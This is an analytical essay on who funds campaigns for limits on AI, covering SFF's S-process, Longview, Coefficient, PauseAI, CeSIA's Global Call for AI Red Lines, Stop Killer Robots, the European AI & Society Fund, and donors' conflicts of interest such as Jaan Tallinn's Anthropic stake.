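The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a process for giving away other people's money. Jaan Tallinn supplied all of the $34.92 million that SFF expected to distribute in its 2025 round, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SFF has organised about $152 million in gifts and grants since 2019, according to a copy of its front page on Longterm Wiki.

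Tallinn does not simply choose the recipients. SFF uses what it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process", which works like this:

1. Tallinn invites possible recommenders, looking for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people, and picks the final group partly at random.
2. The recommenders look through the applications and declare any conflicts of interest.
3. At their first meeting they vote on each declared conflict, and they vote again if a new one comes up. The vote settles whether a recommender has to step aside from an application.
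4. For each application, every recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. They discuss these estimates and revise them.
5. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, setting out how much he would value letting each of them direct another dollar.
6. Software combines both sets of estimates into an amount for each applicant, which Tallinn can adjust.

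The fourth step turns opinions into sums of money, as this invented example shows. Ines, a recommender, has $350,000 to direct. She scores the first dollar to a group called Ash at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. She scores the first dollar to another group, Birch, at 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $600,000. She funds only Ash until it has $200,000, when its next dollar is also worth 6 points. She then funds both groups, keeping the value of the next dollar equal between them. Her money runs out when Ash has $250,000 and Birch has $100,000, at which point another dollar to either would be worth 5 points.

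The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed its process to favour groups that at least one recommender is excited about, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A recommender who thinks a group is useless can give it nothing from their own share of the money, but can't take away what another recommender gave. A campaign for a ban tends to divide opinion, so it should do better under this process than before a committee that needs a majority. In 2024 SFF added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's scores, but it directed only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended.

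Conflicts of interest are a problem in a field this small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, among the recommenders. They held two of the six seats on the main track, which had directed most of the money the previous year. A vote can keep them from scoring MIRI's own application, but they would still score other organisations seeking money from the same pool, including ones that disagree with MIRI about whether to stop AI development. Three of the twelve recommenders chose to remain anonymous, so outsiders can't check where they work.

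Of the people behind these four grantmakers, Tallinn has the most openly stated interest in restricting AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. He also sits on the boards of FLI and its main funder, the Lightcone Foundation. Both are among the most likely sources of money for a prohibition campaign, though he has only one vote on each board.

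To bring in other donors, SFF publishes a list of groups that could use more money than Tallinn is giving them. Since 2025 it has also made some of its grants as matching pledges, which pay out only as the recipient raises money elsewhere, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. A matched group gets at least some income that Tallinn does not control, but it has to find willing donors first, which small campaigns struggle to do.

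### Longview and Macroscopic

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018. It mostly advises rich people on what to give to, so clients usually make the final decision, but Longview also runs its own funds, which its staff can spend. The bulletin's estimate for 2026 is shaky because it doubles the $177 million rise in Longview's published total during the first half of the year. A few large gifts could account for much of that rise, and they might not recur.

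In 2024 SFF, another grantmaker on this list, recommended $522,000 of Tallinn's money for Longview's general costs. That was small compared with the sums Longview directs, but it means the two grantmakers' funding can't be counted as wholly separate in a tally of the field.

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that four people founded in 2019, and it has since changed its name twice. It also makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest. Within AI safety, it focuses on preventing misuse, on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between advanced systems. The bulletin does not list it as accepting donations, which suggests it is spending money it already holds.

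Some of Macroscopic's work is closely related to international limits on AI. It is helping the Astralis Foundation distribute around $10 million for projects on what countries other than the US and China can do about AI. The call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), suggests that such countries could verify agreements as neutral parties, and it invites ideas for helping the great powers coordinate. A treaty would need this sort of groundwork, but a donor could sensibly fund it without funding campaigns for a treaty, or the reverse.

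### What reaches campaigns for prohibition

SFF's 2024 list gives the clearest view of how one of these funders divides its money, because it names the recipients and the amounts. By a rough count, at least $6.1 million of the round's $19.01 million went to groups that mainly do policy work or lobbying. The largest recommendation, $1.62 million, was for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS got another $1.15 million, which brought the two groups' share to about a seventh of the round.

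CAIS, however, does not campaign for a ban. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of leading AI companies signed it, and they would have been unlikely to sign a call to stop developing AI.

SFF recommended $54,000, or 0.3% of the total, for MIRI, which was by then arguing for an international halt. All of this came from the "Freedom Track", a side panel of three recommenders, and none from the six people on the main track. The share would be about 1% if it included CeSIA and The Future Society, which a year later were two of the three organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

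Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI appears on the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published most but not all of its recommendations, so absence doesn't prove that a group wasn't recommended, but for PauseAI US it matches the group's own account of being turned down. A separate appeal, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, describes how the group needed individual donations, plus a grant made to one person for charitable purposes, to survive long enough to compete for large grants. Its executive director was also its only fundraiser. Established organisations can hire someone to write applications, which helps them win money to pay for further fundraising.

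PauseAI's global body was in a similar position and expected to run out of money in October 2026. Its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, hoped for about $1 million a year, part of which would pay for a fundraiser so that PauseAI was never again "one grant away from closing". In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, many times what PauseAI had spent since its founding.

*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests had doubled roughly every seven months. But the numbers started very low. The London march of February 2026, which PauseAI describes as the largest AI safety protest so far, drew about 300 people.

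Miotti and colleagues propose an annual budget of $50 million for ControlAI, which is not on the 2024 list. That is more than Tallinn gave through SFF to all 89 recipients in 2025, so SFF could not pay for the plan even if its recommenders strongly supported it. ControlAI would need money from Coefficient, several of Longview's clients or a donor outside this group of funders.

In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with other parts of AI safety, and thinks the lack of money makes them too cautious to act when they could. Gates founded a grassroots group and wrote the post as an appeal on behalf of such groups, so this judgment isn't neutral, but SFF's figures for 2024 support it.

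### Why funders hold back

Coefficient gives a general reason for refusing proposals and does not mention bans. It expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones" so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. Researchers and donors' advisers around these funders discuss specific objections to pausing AI more openly than the funders do in their own announcements.

Katja Grace, a researcher who wants the public to hear more about the dangers of AI, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that her circle considers it worldly to worry about regulating too much or in the wrong way. Some people also fear that a halt would never end, and some see the public as a wild force that is risky to wake. Grace replies that too much regulation would mostly cause delay, which is a tiny harm compared with a catastrophe. She compares the fear of a permanent halt to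 a burning person refusing water in case they can never get warm again.

Her reply about delay is strong if the danger is large and close. A donor who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, and expects AI to cure diseases, will see more harm in delay. She may also be too confident that people would start again. Governments restricted human cloning decades ago and have shown little interest in returning to it, though the expected profits from cloning were never close to those from AI.

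Da Rui and Fournes respond to objections that bear more directly on whether to fund a movement. Sceptics tell them that public opinion has little effect on such decisions, that nobody could build a big enough movement in time, and that a mass movement would drift into general hostility to technology. On the first objection, they cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who told them that she agreed with their position but needed more public support. One politician's remark is weak evidence, though elected people plausibly avoid fights their voters don't care about. On drift, they point to the licence that lets the global body expel a national group. Expulsion would deal with a rogue chapter, but not with angry people who never joined PauseAI and whom the press might confuse with it.

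They also argue that calling a pause impossible is self-fulfilling, because nobody will work for one if everybody thinks it can't happen. This is partly right, since a funder who waits for proof that a ban is achievable before paying anyone to campaign for it will probably wait forever. But the same argument could be made for any hopeless cause, so it can't by itself justify a grant.

Campos and Schiff suggest that the reason has more to do with how these donors think than with bans themselves. Effective altruists like to measure results, but no one can measure how much a grant reduced the chance of human extinction. Funders therefore rely on indirect signs of success, and which signs they trust depends on the strategy they already believe in. After a year, a research group can show papers and tools, while a protest group can show attendance and press coverage, but a funder who doubts that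 protest works will not be persuaded by larger crowds or more coverage.

Activists with extreme demands can change how people see moderates, which is known as the "radical flank effect". A call for a total ban might make a licensing law look like a reasonable compromise, and then a donor to moderate groups would benefit from the ban campaign without paying for it. Or it might make everyone who worries about AI look like a crank. Scholars have found both effects in other movements, so a cautious funder could reasonably avoid ban campaigns for fear of discrediting the moderates.

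The friendships between funders and AI companies that Campos and Schiff point to could be a less flattering explanation. A donor who doubts that bans can work would make much the same grants as one who wants to stay on good terms with the industry, so we can't tell a donor's motive from a list of recipients.

### If the largest funder leaves

The bulletin's figures for 2025, which include some smaller funders as well as the four described here, total about $555 million. Coefficient provided $400 million of that, or 72%. A group with a $1 million budget funded by the same sources in the same proportions would lose $720,000 if Coefficient dropped it. Its staff of ten would shrink to fewer than three unless the remaining funders increased their grants to more than three and a half times the previous amount.

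Other funders could rescue one such group but could not replace all of Coefficient's funding. Together, the others on the list gave about $155 million, less than two-fifths of Coefficient's total. Based on the bulletin's expectations for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to about 56%, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plan to give much more. The same group would then lose $560,000, a smaller loss but still one that few organisations could absorb.

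Grantees vary considerably around this average. Many have one main funder and would lose nearly all their funding if it withdrew. The figures also leave out FLI, which made $26.7 million in grants in 2025, and they count some money twice where one grantmaker funds another. Most groups that campaign for a ban have no Coefficient grant. They depend on smaller sources, as PauseAI UK did on PauseAI's global body, and a single refusal can threaten them.

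Having several funders protects a group only if they don't all run short of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, a crash in those companies' shares could shrink the budgets of SFF and Coefficient in the same year, and a group funded by both would lose money from each.

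## The funding of three coalitions compared

Some of the grantmakers linked to effective altruism also fund the Global Call for AI Red Lines indirectly, through the organisations that run it. Other coalitions that want limits on AI have different donors. Stop Killer Robots relies mainly on private money that comes through a foundation in Geneva. In Europe, groups that oppose uses such as biometric surveillance (identifying people by their faces or other bodily features) can get grants from a fund that about 20 donors pay into. Comparing the three helps to show whether critics react to how much a campaign depends on its donors or to who those donors are.

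### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call's website lists organisers, signatories and a press address, but no donors. Anyone tracing its funding has to start with the three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

CeSIA began in spring 2024 inside EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that took donations on its behalf until it could register separately. CeSIA made its first appeal for money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. It budgeted $338,000 for twelve months, mostly for salaries, and had already raised $150,000. One would-be donor complained on the site that the appeal had set a high minimum and closed before he could contribute.

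By late 2024 CeSIA had eight employees. It listed its funders as Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, and "a recently established Swedish foundation" that it did not name. Erasmus+, the European Union's education programme, had paid for some of the training camps that CeSIA's staff created. Some of the grants were unrestricted and others were for particular projects, but the list does not include amounts. CeSIA's advisers at the time included a researcher at Anthropic and Siméon Campos, who co-founded EffiSciences and later wrote, with Schiff, the history of AI-safety donors.

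In a second appeal, in December 2025, CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* asked for at least $150,000 to follow up the Global Call in the first half of 2026, and put the cost of a full year at about $400,000. Manifund returns the pledges if a project misses its minimum. Nine days before the appeal closed on 3 January 2026, it had raised nothing, although CeSIA could point to 12 Nobel laureates among the signatories, more than 300 mentions in the media and a presentation at the UN Security Council.

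The money was for two kinds of work. CeSIA wanted to bring the safety teams of AI companies together to agree on common thresholds, meaning the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Its example was AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold was a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's was twofold. A company that stops at twofold loses ground to one that stops at fivefold, so it has a reason to want the same rule for both. CeSIA hoped to write the agreed thresholds into the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and into the guidelines of government AI safety institutes.

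It also planned for staff to meet national missions in New York and Geneva and look for a government willing to champion red lines. They would then seek a G7 statement in June 2026 about preparing for a coordinated slowdown of AI, and a UN General Assembly resolution in September. The $150,000 would pay for two people to lead this work, two or three trips to the UN, a workshop in Singapore, an event at the AI summit in Delhi and professional advice on lobbying the UN. The appeal lists APCO, a commercial public-affairs firm, among its advisers and partners.

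The appeal also quotes Jérôme Barbier, a specialist in UN diplomacy, who thought the approach had a significant chance of success if it got enough resources. But it later lists Barbier as one of the project's own UN consultants, so his opinion is less independent than it first appears.

Half of the plan depended on the companies' cooperation, which a list of donors would not show. CeSIA intended to present common thresholds to them as "protection, not constraint, for responsible labs". There is no sign that any company paid for this. If the companies refused, CeSIA planned to press regulators to set the thresholds without them. This fallback gave it less reason to soften its demands to keep the companies involved, although if they withdrew it would still lose the access that makes its technical work credible.

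The largest sum in CeSIA's appeal was a grant of $2 million over two years, which Longview had recommended on 9 December 2025 but CeSIA had not yet received. CeSIA stressed that this was "only a recommendation". The news may have put off small donors, who had little reason to give $200 to a group that might soon receive $2 million. The grant would provide $1 million a year, about three times CeSIA's first annual budget but, going by the *AI safety funder bulletin*, less than 2% of Longview's AI safety grants in 2025. CeSIA would have to rebuild itself if Longview later dropped the grant, a decision that would have little effect on Longview.

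Most of the events in the appeal went ahead. The Global Call for AI Red Lines reports six workshops in five countries within six months, including in Singapore and Delhi, and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Researchers from AI companies attended, as planned. By the following spring CeSIA was expanding. Its job advertisement, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, offered three posts with a deadline in May 2026 and set out goals for the next 18 months. In a poll CeSIA had commissioned, 42% of French people wanted to pause or significantly slow AI development and 8% wanted to accelerate it.

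CeSIA could not find $150,000 at Christmas but was hiring three people by summer, so it probably received Longview's money or a similar sum from someone else. The job advertisement does not name a donor. CeSIA had at least four other institutional funders, any of which might have provided the money.

The Future Society is older and richer. Founded in 2014, it has its American office in Boston. InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society* profile lists 2021 revenue of $755,388. In 2023 the group declared a budget of €1,990,992 in the EU's lobbying register, as republished on LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* page. Kindora's *Future Society Inc* page, drawn from American tax filings, lists 2024 revenue of $3.4 million, spending of $1.9 million and assets of $3.7 million. Those assets would cover nearly two years of spending if donors have not tied the money to particular projects.

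Kindora lists five donors to The Future Society:

- Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $1.8 million
- Future of Life Institute (FLI), $155,000
- Vanguard Charitable, $126,000
- Founders Pledge, $47,000
- Fathom AI, $20,000

The itemised amounts add up to about $2.1 million, less than half of the $4.5 million total listed on the same page. The page also lists The Future Society's "program expense ratio" as 6,839%, so the page's totals may be unreliable. The bigger problem is that about nine-tenths of the itemised money came through Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, so tax filings name the charity but not the donor.

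Some of the money from Silicon Valley may well be FLI's, since FLI has used a fund there and reports giving The Future Society more than twice what Kindora attributes to FLI. SFF also recommended money for The Future Society in 2024. So at least two of the three organisers draw on donors whose top priority is AI risk, but these records are not enough to work out what share those donors supply.

The Berkeley centre's funding is the hardest to trace because the centre belongs to a public university and files no tax return of its own. FLI has funded another nonprofit's work with the centre. The campaign lists the centre's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, as an organiser. He is also interim executive director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, another FLI grantee, whose 2026 conference included a workshop on red lines. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, signed the Global Call.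 FLI has several links to the campaign, although none of these grants was for the campaign itself.

CeSIA and The Future Society each describe themselves in the launch release as an independent nonprofit, which is accurate in the sense that no donor or company owns them. A sceptical reader would find it more useful to know how much of each group's income comes from its largest donor, but the release doesn't give that share.

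Signatories contribute their names, and some also contribute time and expertise at workshops. The campaign mentions no membership fee and no grants to signatories. The more than 90 organisations on the list are not all funded separately. The *Our funding* page of one signatory, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists Silicon Valley Community Foundation, The Future Society's largest listed donor, among the supporters of particular programmes. The Dreamery and Tanka foundations cover CFG's basic costs for its first five years, so CFG could have refused to sign without risking its survival. Other signatories, such as Peace Movement Aotearoa and the Center for Digital Democracy, come from outside the AI-safety field.

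### Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots has published more about its income than the Global Call has, but less about its donors. Its *Annual Report 2020* contains its fullest accounts, which cover the year to March 2021. The campaign took in $1,164,929 that year. Foundations gave $1,133,336 (97%), individuals gave $690, and governments gave nothing. The year before, governments gave $7,100, which was 0.5% of income.

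Most of the foundation money came from an "anonymous, Geneva-based group of private donors", according to the report. They gave to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which passed the money to Mines Action Canada, a member organisation that acted as the campaign's legal host. The campaign's treasurer then oversaw the spending.

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* and *Annual Report 2024* still name the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation as the main source, but they no longer mention the private group behind it. Someone who read only these two reports would probably think the foundation was the donor. They add one name, United Peace International, which they describe as a private Japanese donor that paid for outreach and advocacy.

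How much the anonymity matters depends on whether the campaign's leaders know the donors' names. If they do, donors can press their wishes in private, and outsiders have no way to notice. If they don't, donors can hardly give instructions and can exert pressure only by ending their donations. A conflict of interest is possible in either case. For example, a donor with shares in an arms company that makes only remotely piloted weapons might gain from a ban on autonomous ones. Nothing suggests that such a donor exists, but readers could not identify one from the published accounts.

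A steering committee of campaigning organisations sets the campaign's strategy. It has nine members, down from ten in early 2021, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. None is a donor foundation. These groups have long histories and their own supporters, so a Geneva donor who wanted to change the campaign's demands would have to persuade several organisations that could survive without the campaign.

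Member organisations have also supplied much of the campaign's support that isn't recorded as income. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign, and Mary Wareham, who worked there, coordinated it for eight years. Article 36, a British group, took over coordination in March 2021, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 stepped down as coordinator in January 2024. Mines Action Canada handled money and staff contracts. The 2020–21 accounts have no line for membership fees, though members may have paid part of the $25,379 recorded as "grants and contributions".

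Stop Killer Robots also funds its member organisations. In the year to March 2021 it gave them $425,100, or 38% of its spending, in 82 grants averaging about $5,200. The total had fallen to $224,900 by 2023–24 and was $232,280 the year after. The campaign also pays for members' travel, and sponsored 19 campaigners to attend a UN meeting in New York in May 2025.

Grants of this size could not buy Amnesty International's agreement, but they might determine whether a small group in Togo or Paraguay works on the subject. A local organisation that already opposes autonomous weapons may have many other causes, and $5,000 can lead it to prioritise this one. The campaign's membership, which reached 301 organisations in 76 countries by the end of 2025, therefore overstates how much activity would continue without the grants. It is better evidence of agreement, since most of these groups signed up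 to a demand that fits their wider work.

The steering committee is responsible for the small grants, which creates a modest conflict of interest. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom sat on the committee in 2020–21, when its Swedish section received a grant. The section used it to produce a 30-page policy paper and win support from two political parties, and the Swedish government later announced that it would take a leading role in working for a ban. The grant seems to have been well spent, and grants to active members are hard to avoid when the most active members also run the coalition. The committee could reduce the conflict, if it doesn't already, by having members leave the room when their own affiliates apply.

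Stop Killer Robots moved to its own legal body, a Swiss association, in August 2025. The campaign's *Annual Report 2025* covers the association's first five months, when it received CHF 1,199,228 (roughly $1.5 million), about 60% as donations and 40% as grants. The Swiss Philanthropy Foundation again supplied most of the campaign's funding. The financial statement does not separate governments from other donors, so the government share for 2025 is unknown.

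The association spent about CHF 481,000 in those five months and ended the year with a surplus of CHF 734,763. At that rate, the surplus would last between seven and eight months. Some of the income may be money transferred from Canada or early payment for 2026, so scaling it up to a full year would be wrong.

As the campaign's legal host, Mines Action Canada could have held up its payments, as any host could. The move ended that risk, but the campaign still relies on the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. The campaign is aware of this, and its stated priority for 2025 was to find more kinds of donors and secure funding for several years at a time. It has since started a newsletter with a donation button and begun asking its social media followers for money.

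Stop Killer Robots' closest ties to governments involve joint work more than money. The campaign ran an event with Austria at the UN in 2025 and lobbied for high attendance at Austria's 2024 conference in Vienna. It also supported regional conferences that governments held in Trinidad and Tobago and in Sierra Leone. The one set of detailed accounts shows almost no state money, so an argument that friendly states influence the campaign would have to rely on this cooperation.

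### The European AI & Society Fund

European campaigns for bans on particular uses of AI involve dozens of organisations that make their own decisions. Many of them receive grants from the European AI & Society Fund. The Fund reports in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that it raised that sum in 18 months. Since 2020 it has worked with 20 funders and awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries.

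The Fund's 18 partners include the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the AI Collaborative (part of The Omidyar Group) and the Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij, which joined with €1 million. If all 18 gave equally towards the €10 million, each would provide about €556,000, and losing one would cost the Fund less than 6% of the total. The real contributions are surely less equal, but Postcode's gift would be only a tenth of the total if the Fund counted it there. By comparison, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the funding from the main AI safety funders in 2025.

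Pooling money protects a grantee from the disapproval of a single foundation. A partner that dislikes one group's campaign would have to leave the Fund or persuade the others, since its money no longer goes directly to that group. But all the grantees now depend on the Fund's choices. The Fund's 18 partners also use it to agree on shared strategies, which could give them more influence over the field together than any of them would have alone.

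The European AI & Society Fund wants to "redirect AI" and describes its aim as AI that works for everyone and not only for a powerful few. According to its *Annual report 2025*, the Fund supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows that year, and more than half of the groups worked on social or environmental justice. It offers flexible grants and quick ones for sudden needs, so recipients have more freedom than they would under a contract for a single report or message.

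Only part of the €13.6 million paid for work resembling a campaign for limits on AI. Some grantees have defended legal protections against biometric surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), which critics want governments to ban outright. Others have brought lawsuits, opposed data centres, investigated large technology companies or pressed for safer chatbots for children. Counting the whole sum as money for bans would exaggerate the campaigns' resources, just as counting all of Coefficient's research grants would exaggerate PauseAI's.

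### The three side by side

The figures below can't simply be ranked. They cover different periods, the Fund's total pays for many organisations, and the Global Call's figure is the amount one of its organisers hoped to raise.

| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Stop Killer Robots | European AI & Society Fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Its organisers, whose donors include SFF, Longview and FLI | Mostly private donors, through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation | 18 partners, including Hewlett, the AI Collaborative and Postcode Loterij |
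| How much | About $400,000 sought for one year of follow-up | $1.16m in 2020–21; CHF 1.2m in August–December 2025 | €10m raised in 18 months; €13.6m awarded since 2020 |
| Government money | EU funds for some training camps, none known for the campaign | None in 2020–21; $7,100 the year before; no separate figure for 2025 | None among the partners named here |
| Who runs it | Staff of CeSIA and The Future Society | Its own Geneva office since 2025, under nine member organisations | Fund staff award the grants; grantees run their own campaigns |
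| What members or grantees contribute | Names, publicity, expertise | Lobbying in their own countries, research, and until 2025 legal hosting | Campaigns, lawsuits, research |
| What they receive | No grants that the campaign mentions | Small grants ($232,280 in 2024–25) and travel | Grants, some at short notice |
| If the largest donor left | CeSIA might have to shrink sharply; The Future Society has reserves | Seven or eight months of reserves at the end of 2025 | Probably a modest loss |

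Losing a single source of funding would hurt Stop Killer Robots and CeSIA more than it would hurt the Fund that supports the European groups, though a group that gets most of its income from the Fund is just as exposed. No published document gives a donor the right to approve any of the three coalitions' positions. The records of donors' private stakes are weakest for Stop Killer Robots, because outsiders can't examine the interests of unnamed donors. Based on these records alone, Stop Killer Robots ought to attract at least as many questions about its funders as the Global Call does.

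### Whose money draws suspicion

Government money attracts suspicion in Europe. Brussels Signal (2025), a news site, accused the European Commission of paying lobbyists to fight companies. One of its examples was Eurocare, which campaigns against harm from alcohol and received €399,897 from the EU in one financial year. Eurocare coordinated a project whose stated aims included working with policymakers and running advocacy campaigns. Brussels Signal also objected that the group's entry in the EU's transparency register left out its roots in the temperance movement.

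Later that year, the PfE Foundation, which is close to the nationalist Patriots for Europe, took up the same theme in *NGOs and Lobbying* (2025). The paper questions whether groups that take EU grants can remain autonomous and criticises the limits of the transparency register. The criticism of the register is fair and applies to AI groups too. Since September 2021, organisations that declare themselves non-commercial no longer have to state what they spend on lobbying, so The Future Society's entry for 2023 gives a total budget but need not show how much of it was spent on influencing the EU.

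These accusations resemble David Sacks's claims about billionaires and AI. In both, a rich funder pays groups that look independent to demand what the funder already wants. They differ in what the funder is supposed to gain. A government can present the resulting pressure as public demand for its own plans, while a technology investor might hope for rules that help a company or spread a philosophy.

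The complaint about government money has little force against the three coalitions. The EU paid for training camps that CeSIA created to teach people technical AI safety, but CeSIA had several private funders for its policy work. By Brussels Signal's reasoning, somebody could still object that CeSIA was advising on the EU's AI rules at the same time. Stop Killer Robots received so little from governments in the years with detailed accounts that it could have lost all of it without cancelling any events.

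Human-rights money seems to draw less suspicion, at least in arguments about AI, but the label is misleading because some of this money comes from technology fortunes. The European AI & Society Fund, whose grantees investigate large technology companies, relies partly on the fortunes of a Hewlett-Packard founder, through the Hewlett Foundation, and of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. If having made money from computers were enough to discredit a donor, the objection would apply to these campaigns as much as to CeSIA.

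Public support doesn't explain the difference either. An Ipsos survey that Stop Killer Robots commissioned in December 2020 found that 62% of people across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. In FLI's American poll, 64% wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe. Campaigners commissioned or promoted both surveys, and the questions differ, but it would be hard to argue from them that only one of the demands is popular and that a hidden sponsor must explain the other.

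Reputation probably matters more. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had campaigned on many other subjects for decades before they opposed autonomous weapons, so few people would suspect that their concern for civilians came from a donor. CeSIA was about 18 months old when it launched the Global Call, and the loss of control over advanced AI is a less familiar danger than a weapon that shoots the wrong person. People who can't judge that danger themselves may ask who funds the campaigners warning about it.

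The coalitions also face different opponents. At a UN meeting in 2020, France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called a new treaty on autonomous weapons "premature". Governments can block or delay a treaty by refusing to negotiate, so they have little need to persuade the public that campaigners are corrupt. AI companies and their investors have no vote at the UN, so they have to win over politicians and voters. Those audiences can follow a story about billionaires more easily than a dispute over capability thresholds.

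Critics also need names to connect donors to campaigns. CeSIA disclosed Longview's $2 million before any of it arrived, and anyone can now cite that figure against the Global Call. Stop Killer Robots has received far more over the years from people in Geneva whom it has never identified, so critics have much less information to cite.

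## Donors with stakes in AI companies

Two of the largest donors to work on AI risk, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Some critics suspect that such donors fund campaigns to protect their shares. This suspicion is plausible for some limits on AI, but a halt to AI development would probably cost shareholders a great deal. A likelier danger is that groups hoping for the donors' money will avoid criticising Anthropic.

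### Conflict of interest, bias and corruption

The private stake in a conflict of interest is often money, but it can also be a job or a family tie. People tend to use the term as an accusation, although it describes a person's situation rather than their behavior.

A doctor who owns part of a scanning clinic and earns $50 for each patient she sends there has a conflict of interest from the day she buys her share, even if every scan she orders is necessary. If she starts ordering scans in doubtful cases, sincerely believing that it is better to be careful, the $50 has biased her judgment. If she orders scans that she knows are useless, she is corrupt.

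Conflicts of interest, bias and corruption each take different evidence to establish. Anyone who sees the clinic's ownership records can confirm the conflict. To detect bias, someone would have to compare Mira's referrals with those of similar doctors who own no clinic. Proving corruption usually takes evidence of what she knew, such as a message to a colleague.

Bias can also occur without a financial conflict of interest. Doctors who trained at a hospital that scanned every patient may order too many scans, even if they earn nothing from them. Similarly, a scientist who owns no shares in AI companies but has warned about AI for years may read new evidence as confirming those warnings.

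Donors who hold shares in AI companies can disclose them, but disclosure would not show which grants the shares had influenced. Selling the shares would remove the conflict of interest, and letting someone without a stake decide the doubtful grants would limit the harm it could do.

### Tallinn's shares

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors in his new company, Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's Russian-language profile *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, its first main funding round. His stake is reportedly now worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). That would be roughly 1% of the company. The newsletter article *Who Funds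 the Watchdogs* adds that he is an observer on Anthropic's board, a role that normally lets an investor attend meetings without voting.

If the $18 billion figure is right, the $34.92 million that Tallinn supplied for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was about 0.2% of his Anthropic stake. Any larger percentage change in the company's share price would affect his wealth more than that year's giving through the fund.

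Tallinn has nevertheless called for a halt that would hurt Anthropic. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans did not keep AI under control. He said AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop." *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported that he would allow companies to keep running their current models during a moratorium. He also said the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models was a step in the right direction.

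The timing makes it hard to read this as a trading tactic. Most holders of Anthropic shares can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). If that restriction covers Tallinn, he was calling for something likely to lower the price of shares he could not yet sell. Some critics mentioned in the BBC's report see stark predictions about AI as advertising for the product. That objection applies more to a warning about how powerful AI will be than to a demand to stop training it.

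Tallinn was also worried about AI before he owned shares in Anthropic. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 and a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, years before Anthropic existed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the same point about the heads of AI companies, many of whom gave their warnings before they had companies to promote. Tallinn's shares therefore can't be the origin of his views, but they could still have affected how he acts on them, for example by making him slower to criticise Anthropic than its competitors.

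The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its finances page that Tallinn, a past donor and a director since the start, takes part in decisions like the other four directors and follows the same rules on conflicts of interest. FLI adds that no other donor influences its positions, thereby conceding that Tallinn does, as any director would.

FLI also lists Anthropic among the companies whose money it won't accept, but this refusal does not apply to a director who owns part of Anthropic. FLI does not say in its statement whether Tallinn steps aside when the board discusses a position that could affect the value of his shares. Almost every position on superintelligence could affect it, so a strict rule would exclude him from most of FLI's work on AI. A rule covering only decisions that name Anthropic would be easier to follow but would miss most of the conflict.

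SaferAI scores AI companies on their safety practices, so it is a more direct test of whether Tallinn's stake in Anthropic affects the work he funds. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies him as SaferAI's main funder and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on the method behind the ratings. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has lowered its score several times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

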